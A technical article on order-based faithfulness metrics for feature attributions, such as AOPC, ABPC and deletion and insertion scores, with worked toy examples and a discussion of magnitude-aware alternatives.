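# Order-based faithfulness metrics for feature attribution

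## What the metrics measure and why only the order of scores counts

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature (such as a pixel, a word or a table column) an importance score, a number for how much that feature contributed to the output. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic model that predicts meningitis for a patient whose physician is confident of influenza. The physician might dismiss the prediction as an error if it came without an explanation. An attribution that ranks "fever" and "stiff neck" highest gives the physician a reason to look again.

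Whether it is a good reason depends on what the model used. Suppose the model had actually used the name of the hospital ward in the patient's notes. An explanation with "stiff neck" at the top would still convince the physician, because physicians expect a stiff neck in meningitis. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks convincing to people, and faithful if it reflects what the model uses. (Some papers write "fidelity" for faithfulness.) An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an image attribution can exactly match the box that human annotators drew around an object and still be unfaithful, if the model relies on something outside the box.

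Nobody has the true importance scores for a deep network, so researchers usually test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and watching how the model's output changes. Since most models accept only complete inputs, "removing" a feature means overwriting it with a stand-in value, called the baseline. The baseline might be black or a blurred copy of the image for a pixel, the dataset mean for a column, or a mask token for a word. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of baseline can change which attribution method scores best.

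The tester removes features one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and records the model's output after each removal until none of the original input remains. The perturbation curve plots this output against the number of removed features. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), the faster the curve falls, the more faithful the explanation.

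### From the curve to a score

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, turns the curve into one number. For a model f and an input x with N features in ranked order,

AOPC = (1/N) Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x with the first k ranked features removed) ], with k running from 1 to N.

Each term is the drop in output after k removals, and the AOPC is the average drop. When the highest-ranked features are removed first, a higher AOPC is better. Papers differ in details of the calculation, such as whether they count the untouched input as a step or join the points with straight lines. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) show in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that such choices shift the area by the same amount for every order, so they do not affect comparisons between orders.

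The formula contains the model, the input and an order of features. The importance scores affect it only by determining that order. To prove this, let e be the list of scores and g any strictly increasing function.

1. eᵢ > eⱼ exactly when g(eᵢ) > g(eⱼ), so sorting g(e) gives the same order as sorting e.
2. The AOPC depends on the scores only through that order, so e and g(e) have the same AOPC.

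Doubling every score, adding a thousand to each, or replacing each with its rank does not change the AOPC. We call any metric with this property an "order-based metric."

A small model makes it concrete. Take f = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃, the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of 0 for every feature. The output starts at 1, and removing a feature takes away exactly its coefficient. Here are four attributions for that prediction:

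| Attribution | Importance scores | Order of removal | Drop after 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.767 |
| B | (100, 2, 1) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.767 |
| C | (0.34, 0.33, 0.32) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.767 |
| D | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 2, 1, 3 | 0.3, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.700 |

A is exactly right. B scores feature 1 fifty times as high as feature 2, when the true ratio is five to three, and C scores all three features nearly equally. Both still do as well as A on the metric because they keep the features in the correct order. D has the right three scores but swaps two of them, and it is the only one that does worse.

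Taking absolute values is not a strictly increasing change, though people often treat it as harmless. It can reorder the scores when contributions have opposite signs. In an example from Samek and colleagues, a network predicts that a sample of concrete will be weak. Low cement content and young age push the prediction down, while a high quantity of blast furnace slag partly offsets them. If feature 2 in the toy model counts against the output, so that the contributions are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, removing features in the signed order (1, 3, 2) gives an AOPC of 0.533. Removing them in order of absolute size (1, 2, 3) gives 0.367, even though the attribution is correct in both cases. Published metrics handle signs differently. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the formulas in use, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found one metric that takes absolute values and another that keeps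 only the features with positive scores.

The definition also leaves open how to break ties. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines the ranking as a permutation that breaks ties "according to some deterministic rule". Without such a rule, the score has no definite value. The choice of rule can also change the score a lot. For example, an attribution that gives all three features of the toy model a score of 1 carries no information. If the software breaks ties from left to right, this attribution gets a faithfulness score of 0.767, the best possible. If it breaks them from right to left, the score is 0.567, the worst possible. Breaking ties at random gives 0.667 on average. Any method that clips negative scores to zero, or gives one score to a whole patch of pixels, will produce many ties.

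### Where magnitude comes back in

It would be wrong to conclude that magnitudes have no influence on the AOPC. The easiest place to see their influence is an additive model, one whose output is a constant plus a separate function of each feature. Removing feature j from such a model lowers the output by a fixed amount cⱼ, its true contribution, whatever else is already gone. Hama and colleagues worked out the area for this case. The feature at position k disappears at step k and stays away until step N, so its contribution counts N − k + 1 times:

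AOPC = (1/N) [ N·c₍₁₎ + (N−1)·c₍₂₎ + … + 1·c₍N₎ ],

where c₍ₖ₎ is the contribution of the feature at position k. The rearrangement inequality states that a sum of products of two lists is largest when both lists run in the same direction. The weights N, N−1, …, 1 descend, so the best order is the one in which the true contributions descend too.

Now let two neighbours at positions k and k+1 trade places. One contribution loses a weight of 1 and the other gains it, so the AOPC falls by

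(c₍ₖ₎ − c₍ₖ₊₁₎) / N.

The position k no longer appears, so swapping two adjacent features worsens the score by the same amount at the top of the ranking as at the bottom, provided the gap in contribution is the same. In the table, D differs from A by one such swap, and their scores differ by (0.5 − 0.3)/3 = 0.067. For the same gap, swapping two features m places apart worsens the score m times as much.

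So the size of the penalty depends on how much the model uses each feature, not on the size of the attribution's scores. D's mistake worsens its result by 0.067 whether its scores for the two features are 0.3 and 0.5 or 0.399 and 0.401. If the model had used the two features almost equally, the same mistake would have brought almost no penalty. This seems sensible, since confusing two features of nearly equal weight is not very misleading. It is harder to defend ignoring where in the ranking a mistake falls, because a physician who reads only the top two words doesn't need words 80 and 81 in the right order. One remedy is to stop the curve after the first K features are removed, so that a swap entirely beyond position K brings no penalty.

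Many papers report a second score, for removal in the opposite direction with the least relevant features first, where a lower value is better. For an additive model this second score is redundant. Reversing the order moves the feature at position k to position N − k + 1, where its weight is k. The two weights of every feature then add up to N + 1, and therefore

AOPC(order) + AOPC(reversed order) = ((N+1)/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N).

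The right-hand side does not depend on the order. The two scores are 0.767 and 0.567 for attribution A and 0.700 and 0.633 for D, and both pairs sum to 1.333. The same holds for two four-feature linear models in Edin and colleagues. Their scores are 0.75 and 0.50 for one model and 0.90 and 0.35 for the other, and each pair sums to 1.25, or 5/4. For an additive model, a researcher who presents both directions as separate evidence therefore counts the same evidence twice.

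This holds only for a full-length curve. If the tester stops after one removal, the most-relevant-first score depends on the top-ranked feature and the least-relevant-first score depends on the bottom-ranked one, and neither feature determines the other.

It also fails when features interact, as they do in any deep network. Hama and colleagues show this with a three-feature example. In one version, removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 3, feature 2 alone by 2 and feature 3 alone by 1. Features 1 and 2 overlap, however, so removing both lowers the output by 3.5 instead of 5. A standard way to divide such effects among features is the Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect over all the orders in which the features could be removed. The Shapley values here are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which ranks the features 1, 2, 3. Removing them in that order produces total drops of 3, 3.5 and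 4.5, an average of 3.67. The ranking 1, 3, 2 produces drops of 3, 4 and 4.5, an average of 3.83. It scores higher because, once feature 1 is removed, removing feature 2 lowers the output by only another 0.5, while removing feature 3 lowers it by 1.

Removing the least relevant feature first reverses the result in the same example. The ranking 1, 2, 3 now averages 2.83 and the ranking 1, 3, 2 averages 3.17, so the Shapley ranking is better. When features interact, the second direction does add information, and the two directions can disagree about which attribution is more faithful. Hama and colleagues do not regard a conflict between the Shapley ranking and the area as an error in either. The Shapley value averages over many removal orders while the curve follows only one, and they treat each as a reasonable proxy for the other.

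For some models with interactions, a single order is still optimal at every cut-off. Logistic regression, for example, passes an additive sum through an increasing function. Removing the largest contributions first gives the lowest possible sum at every step, and therefore the lowest possible output, so descending order is still best. Møller and colleagues give a more general condition, which they state for adding features rather than removing them. If the best set of n features is always contained in the best set of n + 1, a single order is optimal at every cut-off.

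### The case for ranks

The main practical argument for ignoring magnitudes is that attribution methods do not share a unit. Subhash and colleagues note that some methods assign both positive and negative scores and others only non-negative ones. Scores can differ widely even for one feature of a simple model. Sarpong and Commey take f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in x, gives the feature a score of 0.034. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, gives it 0.993, the whole difference in output. The two scores measure different things, so comparing them directly would require a common unit, but every such method does supply an order.

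The order also matters because users look at the highest-scoring features first. The physician in the meningitis case will probably read the top two or three words and act on those. A score of 0.38 instead of 0.41 for "stiff neck" is unlikely to change what the physician does if the ranking stays the same.

However, a user who sees attribution B will believe that feature 1 explains nearly everything, and no order-based metric will detect the mistake. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) therefore tests the ranking and, separately, whether the ratio between the top two scores matches the ratio of the two features' effects. Attribution methods also disagree on how to rank features. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orders.

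"Relative ranking matters more than absolute scores" is therefore a sentence that people can mean in three ways:

- It can describe the metrics: AOPC and its relatives depend on the order of the importance scores and on nothing else about them. That is a matter of definition, and the proof above settles it.
- It can be a claim about explanations: the order is what a user needs, or the order is all that anyone can test. No proof settles that. It depends on what the user wants to do and on how well the tests of magnitude work.
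- It can concern the number that a metric returns. Edin and colleagues ask whether an AOPC of 0.25 is high. It is if the best possible order on that model reaches 0.3, and it is not if the best possible order reaches 0.8. An AOPC then means little until one sets it beside other scores for the same model and input.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and papers slide between them fairly often.

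### How faithfulness is classified now

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways of measuring faithfulness, which they say are not equivalent. Perturbation response is the removal test, which takes out the top features and measures the drop. Functional faithfulness checks whether the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. For causal faithfulness, they cite work that separates faithfulness from plausibility but give no formula, so it is more of a warning than a metric.

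The four attributions from the toy model show that the two computable notions can disagree widely, so neither check can replace the other. D adds up to exactly 1.0 and passes the bookkeeping check with its features in the wrong order. C adds up to 0.99 and nearly passes. B adds up to 103 and fails badly, although its order is perfect. Sarpong and Commey also observe that some methods pass the bookkeeping check trivially, because they are built so that the scores must add up. In their table of metrics, they describe the area under insertion and deletion curves, the image version of the removal test, as a measure of the "ordering quality of attribution". That label is more modest than "faithfulness", and I think it is very accurate.

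They close with a checklist of ten things that a study using attributions should report:

1. the model and the exact output under explanation, such as a probability or the raw score before it;
2. what counts as a feature, and whether the scores are signed, absolute, clipped or smoothed;
3. the baseline;
4. how the method represents an absent feature;
5. the path or sampling scheme;
6. which formal axioms the method satisfies;
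7. the approximation budget and random seeds;
8. a sanity check, for instance whether the attribution changes when one randomises the model's weights;
9. at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known failure modes that apply.

Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an established standard, and their literature search ended in April 2025. The first three items matter most for order-based metrics. The second covers the absolute-value problem. The first matters because the invariance proof concerns only the importance scores, and switching the model's output from a raw score to a probability does change the AOPC. The list omits the tie-breaking rule and the number of removal steps, both of which can change the result. It also doesn't require a reference point for the faithfulness score. Their example report for an image classifier gives an insertion area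 of 0.74 without a figure for a random order.

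## Removing and adding pixels: pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

The insertion area of 0.74 in Sarpong and Commey's example comes from a family of image tests that researchers developed between 2015 and 2018. The tests differ in what replaces a pixel and in whether they change the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels first.

### Pixel flipping

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the attribution method LRP. LRP passes the network's output back through the layers, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that produced it, until every pixel has a share, which is its score. Positive scores are evidence for the class and negative scores are evidence against it. To check the scores, the team flipped pixels and observed how the prediction changed.

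They used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits in which almost every pixel is either black or white. With white coded as −1 and black as 1, multiplying a pixel by −1 turns one into the other. The classifier was a network with three hidden layers of 1,296 units each and an accuracy of 99.2%. Most of the tests used threes and fours (1,011 and 983 images, by the paper's count), and the team tried several orders:

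- Highest-scoring pixels first, wherever they lay. The prediction for the correct digit fell sharply.
- Highest-scoring background pixels first, leaving the strokes of the digit alone. The prediction again fell fast, and threes turned into eights.
- Pixels with scores closest to zero first. The prediction declined only slowly.
- Pixels that counted most strongly against a wrong digit, such as "eight" for an image of a three. Partway through, the network read the threes as eights. Fours moved only moderately towards "nine", because the flips left "a noisy blob on top of a stick".

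The result for background pixels explains why the team did not evaluate LRP against the outline of the digit. A 3 differs from an 8 by the gaps on its left side, so a faithful attribution has to give high scores to some background pixels.

It also shows that flipping can both remove and add information. Blackening a gap in a 3 removes evidence for "three" and draws part of an 8, so the drop in the prediction combines both effects.

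The test that starts with the scores closest to zero depends on where zero lies relative to the scores, so it is not order-based in the sense of the previous section. For example, if three pixels have scores 3, 1 and −2, the test starts with the second pixel, then takes the third and then the first. Adding 2 to every score gives 5, 3 and 0, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but the test now starts with the third pixel. The later image tests discard the information about where zero lies.

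Flipping works only where a pixel has an obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues warn that photographs might need masks designed for each category, because a grey box can hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

### Region perturbation

The extension to photographs came from largely the same team. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, define a heatmap as an ordered list of image locations r₁, r₂, …, r_L. The scores serve to put the locations in order and have no further role. The tester then applies a recursion:

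x⁽⁰⁾ = x, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ) for k from 1 to L,

where g destroys the information at one location. In the main experiments, g fills a square of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours. The AOPC is then

AOPC = (1/(L+1)) ⟨ Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩, with k running from 0 to L,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. The term for k = 0 is always zero. Compared with the formula in the previous section, the only other change is that the sum is divided by L + 1 instead of by the number of steps. With 100 steps this lowers every method's score by about 1%.

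Each square covers 0.157% of the image, so 100 steps replace 15.7% of it. The curve stops there because Samek and colleagues consider the order of the irrelevant regions unimportant. They repeated the random filling ten times to reduce noise and used 5,040 images from each of three collections. ILSVRC2012 contains photographs of objects, while MIT Places and SUN397 contain photographs of scenes. One network classified the objects, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes.

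They compared LRP with two older methods, sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, and used a random pixel order as the baseline. Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by the size of the output's gradient with respect to that pixel. Deconvolution sends the output backwards through the network's filters and drops negative signals on the way.

The paper plots the results as curves relative to the random order and has no table of AOPC values. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. Whether sensitivity analysis beat a random order depended on the images. With the same classifier, it did worse than random on SUN397 but clearly better on MIT Places, at least over the first steps. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images differ from the ones the network was trained on, and that gradients are unreliable on such images.

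The size of the square also affected which method came second. When the team repeated the comparison with squares from a single pixel up to 19 by 19, LRP always came first, but deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis only with the two largest sizes, 9 by 9 and 19 by 19. Deconvolution maps tend to look like the networks' first-layer filters, which were 11 pixels wide, so a large square can remove a whole filter response at once.

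An AOPC depends on the images and the network as well as the heatmap. Scores were higher on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene collections. Samek and colleagues attribute this to clutter, because a busy scene has evidence almost everywhere and a good order therefore gains less over a random one. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, they computed the AOPC at successive stages of a network's training and found that it rose and fell with the network's accuracy, so a higher AOPC on a different model may just mean that the model is better.

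As an independent check, they measured how well the heatmaps compress, reasoning that a good heatmap is sparse and not noisy. On SUN397, the average file size in the larger of the two formats was 154 KB for LRP, 166 KB for deconvolution and 183 KB for sensitivity analysis. This ranks the methods in the same order as the AOPC. File size depends on the scores but doesn't involve the model, and a simple heatmap can be wrong.

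Region perturbation can also be applied to classifiers other than neural networks. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used it on Fisher vector classifiers, an older kind of image classifier that pools statistics from many small patches. LRP again ordered the regions better than chance. Besides the area, they recorded how often the prediction changed sign at some point during the removal.

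### The area between the curves

In an appendix, Samek and colleagues add removal from the other end of the list. Step k now destroys location r_{L+1−k}. Written this way, the list has to cover the whole image: if it held only the top 100 regions, "least relevant first" would begin with the hundredth best. They then take the gap between the two curves, the area between perturbation curves or ABPC:

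ABPC = (1/(L+1)) ⟨ Σₖ [ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ with least relevant first) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ with most relevant first) ] ⟩.

A larger ABPC is better. The original output cancels out of the difference, so the ABPC is the most-relevant-first AOPC minus the least-relevant-first AOPC. In the three-feature model of the previous section, again dividing by N, attribution A gets 0.767 − 0.567 = 0.200 and D gets 0.700 − 0.633 = 0.067. For an additive model and a full-length curve, the two AOPCs add up to a constant, so the ABPC is twice the most-relevant-first AOPC, minus that constant, and ranks attributions the same way as that AOPC does.

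The ABPC does have one advantage over the AOPC in having a fixed reference point. A random ranking of the whole image has an ABPC of zero on average, whatever the model, because the reverse of a random order is also a random order.

Samek and colleagues introduced the ABPC to choose how to destroy regions. Using LRP heatmaps on SUN397, they compared two kinds of random colour, the average colour at each location, and blurring. Both random fills gave a much larger ABPC than the other two. The network could still classify many of the images after their most relevant regions had been blurred. They note that the ABPC depends on the heatmap, the output under study and the fill, so a difference in ABPC can be attributed to the heatmap only if the other two stay fixed.

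Negative scores complicate the second direction, in which the least relevant regions are removed first. LRP gives negative scores to regions that count against the class. Those regions rank last, so they are removed first, and the output may rise above its starting value. Sensitivity analysis has no negative scores, so the same procedure starts by removing regions that have hardly any effect.

### Deletion and insertion

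*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores that image papers now commonly report. RISE is an attribution method that needs no access to the network's internals. It darkens random parts of an image thousands of times, records the class probability each time, and scores each pixel by the average probability over the masks that left it visible.

The deletion score takes an image and a ranking of its pixels:

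1. Record the probability of the predicted class on the original image.
2. Set the next batch of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, to zero, and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve. Lower is better.

To compute the insertion score, the tester starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels batch by batch, again from the top of the ranking, until the image is complete. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better.

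Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred canvas because pixels pasted onto a plain one form sharp-edged shapes that can mislead the classifier. An oval patch, for example, may look like a balloon. They also mention that the blurred canvas raised the insertion scores of all methods, but that alone is a weak reason to prefer it, since a change that raises every score need not make the comparison more accurate. They do not use blurring for deletion, where the aim is to make the classifier fail as quickly as possible, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. This agrees with what Samek's team had found for blurring. How a model reacts to such unnatural images is a problem for every test of this kind.

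The RISE paper compared its method with three others on the ImageNet validation images. Grad-CAM weights the activations in a late layer of the network by the gradients of the class score. The sliding-window method covers one square of the image at a time and measures the drop in the class score. LIME switches whole segments of the image on and off and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

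| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

The four methods rank in the same order in every column, so deletion and insertion agree here. Some of the gaps are small, though. LIME and Grad-CAM differ by 0.0015 on ResNet50 deletion, and RISE leads LIME by 0.0034 on VGG16 deletion, while RISE's standard deviation over three runs was 0.0025. The paper reports a standard deviation only for RISE. RISE also used 8,000 masked images per explanation on ResNet50 and 4,000 on VGG16, while LIME used 1,000 samples. The table doesn't include a random order, so we can't tell how close a random ranking would come to a deletion score of 0.12.

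Ties may also matter, because LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score and the published procedure does not specify which of them to remove first.

Insertion scores were better on ResNet50, but all four methods had better deletion scores on VGG16, although Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect from the better classifier. The results probably differ because both scores are areas under the raw probability curve. A less confident network starts from a lower probability, which makes both areas smaller, and a smaller area counts as good for deletion and bad for insertion. If so, comparing explanations across models with either score requires some correction for the height of the curve.

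The same paper reports the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object. This test also depends only on the order of the scores, but it measures agreement with people, so it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. On one collection, with ResNet50, RISE reached 88.9%, and two methods that use the network's internals did slightly better, at 89.2% and 90.6%.

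The deletion and insertion scores can also be used with object detectors, which locate objects as well as classify them. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces the class probability with the similarity between the original detection and the detector's output on the altered image.

### Which tests are redundant

It helps to list which pixels keep their original values after k steps. Suppose the image has N pixels, and all the tests use the same baseline and remove or add one pixel at a time.

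| Test | Original pixels after k steps | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Most-relevant-first removal | ranks k+1 to N | output falls early |
| RISE's deletion | ranks k+1 to N | output falls early |
| Least-relevant-first removal | ranks 1 to N−k | output stays high |
| Insertion | ranks 1 to k | output rises early |

The first two rows describe the same procedure, so the area over one curve is large when the area under the other is small. Insertion produces the same images as least-relevant-first removal, in reverse order. For example, the top 10 pixels are visible both after 10 insertions and after the N − 10 least relevant pixels have been removed. The areas under these two curves are therefore equal. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) relies on this connection to report only the two removal directions, without insertion and deletion.

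RISE's deletion and insertion, by contrast, use complementary images. When insertion shows the top k pixels, deletion hides those k and shows the rest. Deletion and insertion are therefore separate tests unless the model is additive. A most-relevant-first AOPC and a deletion score are the same test if they use the same baseline, so reporting both repeats one test.

This seems to contradict Møller and colleagues' statement that, with one baseline, the areas under the insertion and deletion curves sum to one. Let c(i) be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's full output and its output when it sees only the top i of d features. Their insertion curve is c(i), and their deletion curve is 1 − c(d − i), the loss of similarity when only the top d − i features remain. The i removed features are therefore the lowest-ranked ones, so the formula describes least-relevant-first removal, although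 the sentence before the formula describes removal "in the order of decreasing relevance".

With that reading the claim is almost exactly right. Both areas are averages over i from 1 to d. The insertion average contains c(1) to c(d) and the deletion average contains c(0) to c(d − 1), so when one adds them everything cancels except the two ends:

insertion area + deletion area = 1 + [c(d) − c(0)]/d.

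For attribution A in the three-feature model, with the output itself as the similarity, this gives 0.767 + 0.567 = 1.333, or 1 + 1/3. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the remainder is at most 0.00002. Including the starting point in both averages removes the remainder.

The identity does not hold for RISE's deletion. Suppose a model has two features and outputs 1 when at least one is present and 0 otherwise. The insertion curve is 0, 1, 1 and RISE's deletion curve is 1, 1, 0. With straight lines between the points, each area is 0.75 and the sum is 1.5. If the model instead outputs 1 only when both features are present, the curves are 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0, each area is 0.25, and the sum is 0.5. The two features are interchangeable in each model, so neither ranking is better. Yet either ranking scores well on insertion and badly on deletion in the first model, and the reverse in the second.

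Additive models are the exception. Their output with only the top k features and their output with only the other features add up to the same total for every k, so the two RISE areas sum to a constant if both use the same baseline.

This matters because Møller and colleagues argue that their results on optimising the insertion curve, the basis of their attribution method Ra-NEM, also hold for the deletion curve. The results do hold for the deletion curve in the formula, but the three-feature example from Hama and colleagues shows that they can fail for RISE's deletion. Suppose the output in that example falls from 4.5 to 0 during deletion. The ranking 1, 2, 3 wins on insertion, with an average output of 3.17 against 2.83 for the ranking 1, 3, 2. On deletion, where lower is better, 1, 3, 2 wins with an average of 0.67 against 0.83.

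The two tests also tend to favour different kinds of heatmap. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion rewards maps that pick out a small decisive region, while insertion rewards maps that spread out and include secondary evidence. Computing the paper's own attribution on a finer grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so they reflect where the top-ranked pixels lie, not the contrast of the map.

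The same paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. But a full deletion curve ends on an image with nothing left in it, so both tests cover the full range between the two. The argument is stronger when applied to the part of each curve that changes most. With a good ranking, most of the drop in the deletion curve occurs while the image is still largely intact, whereas most of the rise in the insertion curve occurs while the image is still largely baseline.

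### What the area hides

Two quite different curves can have the same area. Take an additive model with four features that contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 1. One attribution swaps the top two features and another swaps the bottom two:

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.750 |
| Top two swapped (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.725 |
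| Bottom two swapped (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.725 |

The curves for the two faulty orders cross at the second removal. Both orders have an AOPC of 0.725, although only one of the attributions correctly identifies the single most important feature. The curves show this difference, and so would an AOPC that stops after one removal, at 0.3 against 0.4. This is a good reason to plot the AOPC against the number of steps, as Samek's team did.

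Averaging over images also hides differences between them. Suppose that for half of the images the probability drops from 1 to 0 when 10% of the pixels are gone, and for the other half when 50% are gone. The average deletion score is 0.3, the same as if the probability dropped at 30% for every image. In the first case, however, the explanations work very well on half of the images and much worse on the rest, which a user would want to know.

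The area also doesn't show when the predicted label changes. A classifier's score may drop from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label, while a smaller drop from 0.55 to 0.45 may change it. For individual digits, Bach and colleagues flipped 1% of the pixels at a time until the predicted label changed. The percentage of pixels flipped by that point is easier to interpret than the area.

### Use in recent papers

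There seems to be no published count of how many papers use these scores. Møller and colleagues say that researchers "often" assess faithfulness through deletion and insertion curves, and other recent work is consistent with that. For example, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses the AOPC among other criteria, and classes it as a measure of faithfulness because the score tests whether the explanation's ordering agrees with the model's behaviour.

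Researchers have also applied these tests to data other than photographs. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) removes regions of three-dimensional scans in both orders, most important first and least important first, and reports the AOPC and the ABPC. It also reports normalised versions of both, because the output range differs from scan to scan.

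*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applies most-relevant-first removal to models that process brain activity recorded by scalp electrodes. These models can produce negative outputs, for which the standard formula gives a negative area. The paper therefore removes channels over 10 steps, starting with those with the most positive relevance scores when the output is positive and the most negative scores when it is negative. It also tests a single electrode order, based on LRP scores averaged over many recordings, on every recording. On average, this fixed order had an AOPC comparable to that of a common gradient method that computes a new ranking for each recording, but its results varied more between recordings.

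## Metrics that also read the size of the scores

Deletion, insertion and AOPC use the importance scores only to sort the pixels. Since 2022, several papers have criticised this because two maps with the same order can look completely different.

In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) demonstrated the problem with a heatmap for one bird photograph from the CUB-200-2011 dataset. They multiplied every score by a coefficient and then applied the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. A larger coefficient concentrates the map on fewer pixels without changing the order in which the pixels rank. The paper shows four versions of the map, from diffuse to tightly focused, and all four have the same deletion and insertion scores.

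In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) took an attribution map for a picture of an oystercatcher and added 5% or 10% of its largest score to every pixel. This didn't change the result of SIC, a variant of the insertion test, and it wouldn't change the result of any other order-based metric. They consider this a failure because they want a pixel with twice the score to have twice the effect. Adding the same number to every score changes the ratios between scores, which multiplying them all by the same number would not do.

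*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores (1, 2, 3) with (1, 1.1, 100). Both lists rank the features in the same order, but a reader would conclude from the second that the first two features hardly matter.

All the remedies compare the scores with changes in the model's output, but they differ in how close a match they require.

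### Correlating scores with output changes

The simplest approach is to remove each feature separately from the complete input and check whether larger drops go with larger scores. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, includes a metric of this kind by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) in its catalogue of explanation metrics. For single features it amounts to

faithfulness = Corrⱼ ( eⱼ , f(x) − f(x without feature j) ),

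where eⱼ is the score of feature j and Corr is the Pearson correlation across features. The correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

For the toy model from the first section, f = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃, the correlations are 1.00 for attribution A, 0.95 for B, 0.98 for C and 0.14 for D. The swap in D lowers the correlation sharply, but correlation is barely affected by exaggeration like that in B, which is the kind of error Li and colleagues complain about. Their own two lists have a correlation of 0.87 with each other.

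Removing one feature at a time says nothing about features that work together. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore defined a condition for groups of features, which they call Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every group S of n features,

Σ eⱼ (over the features j in S) = f(x) − f(x without S).

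When n is the total number of features, the condition is the bookkeeping check from the first section. Few attributions satisfy it exactly for other values of n, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close they come. For each n, they drew 100 random groups of n features from an input, calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation, and averaged it over about a thousand inputs.

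The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues (2020) has the same form. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives it as

faithfulness correlation = Corr_S ( Σ eⱼ (over j in S) , f(x) − f(x without S) ),

with S drawn at random from all groups of a fixed size n.

Gomez and colleagues instead record two values at each step of the deletion curve: the score of the removed patch and the resulting drop in the class score. The deletion correlation is the correlation between these two lists. The insertion correlation is calculated the same way, using the rise in the class score as each patch is inserted. They present these as the first metrics they know of for the "calibration" of a heatmap, although Ancona's team had correlated scores with output changes five years earlier.

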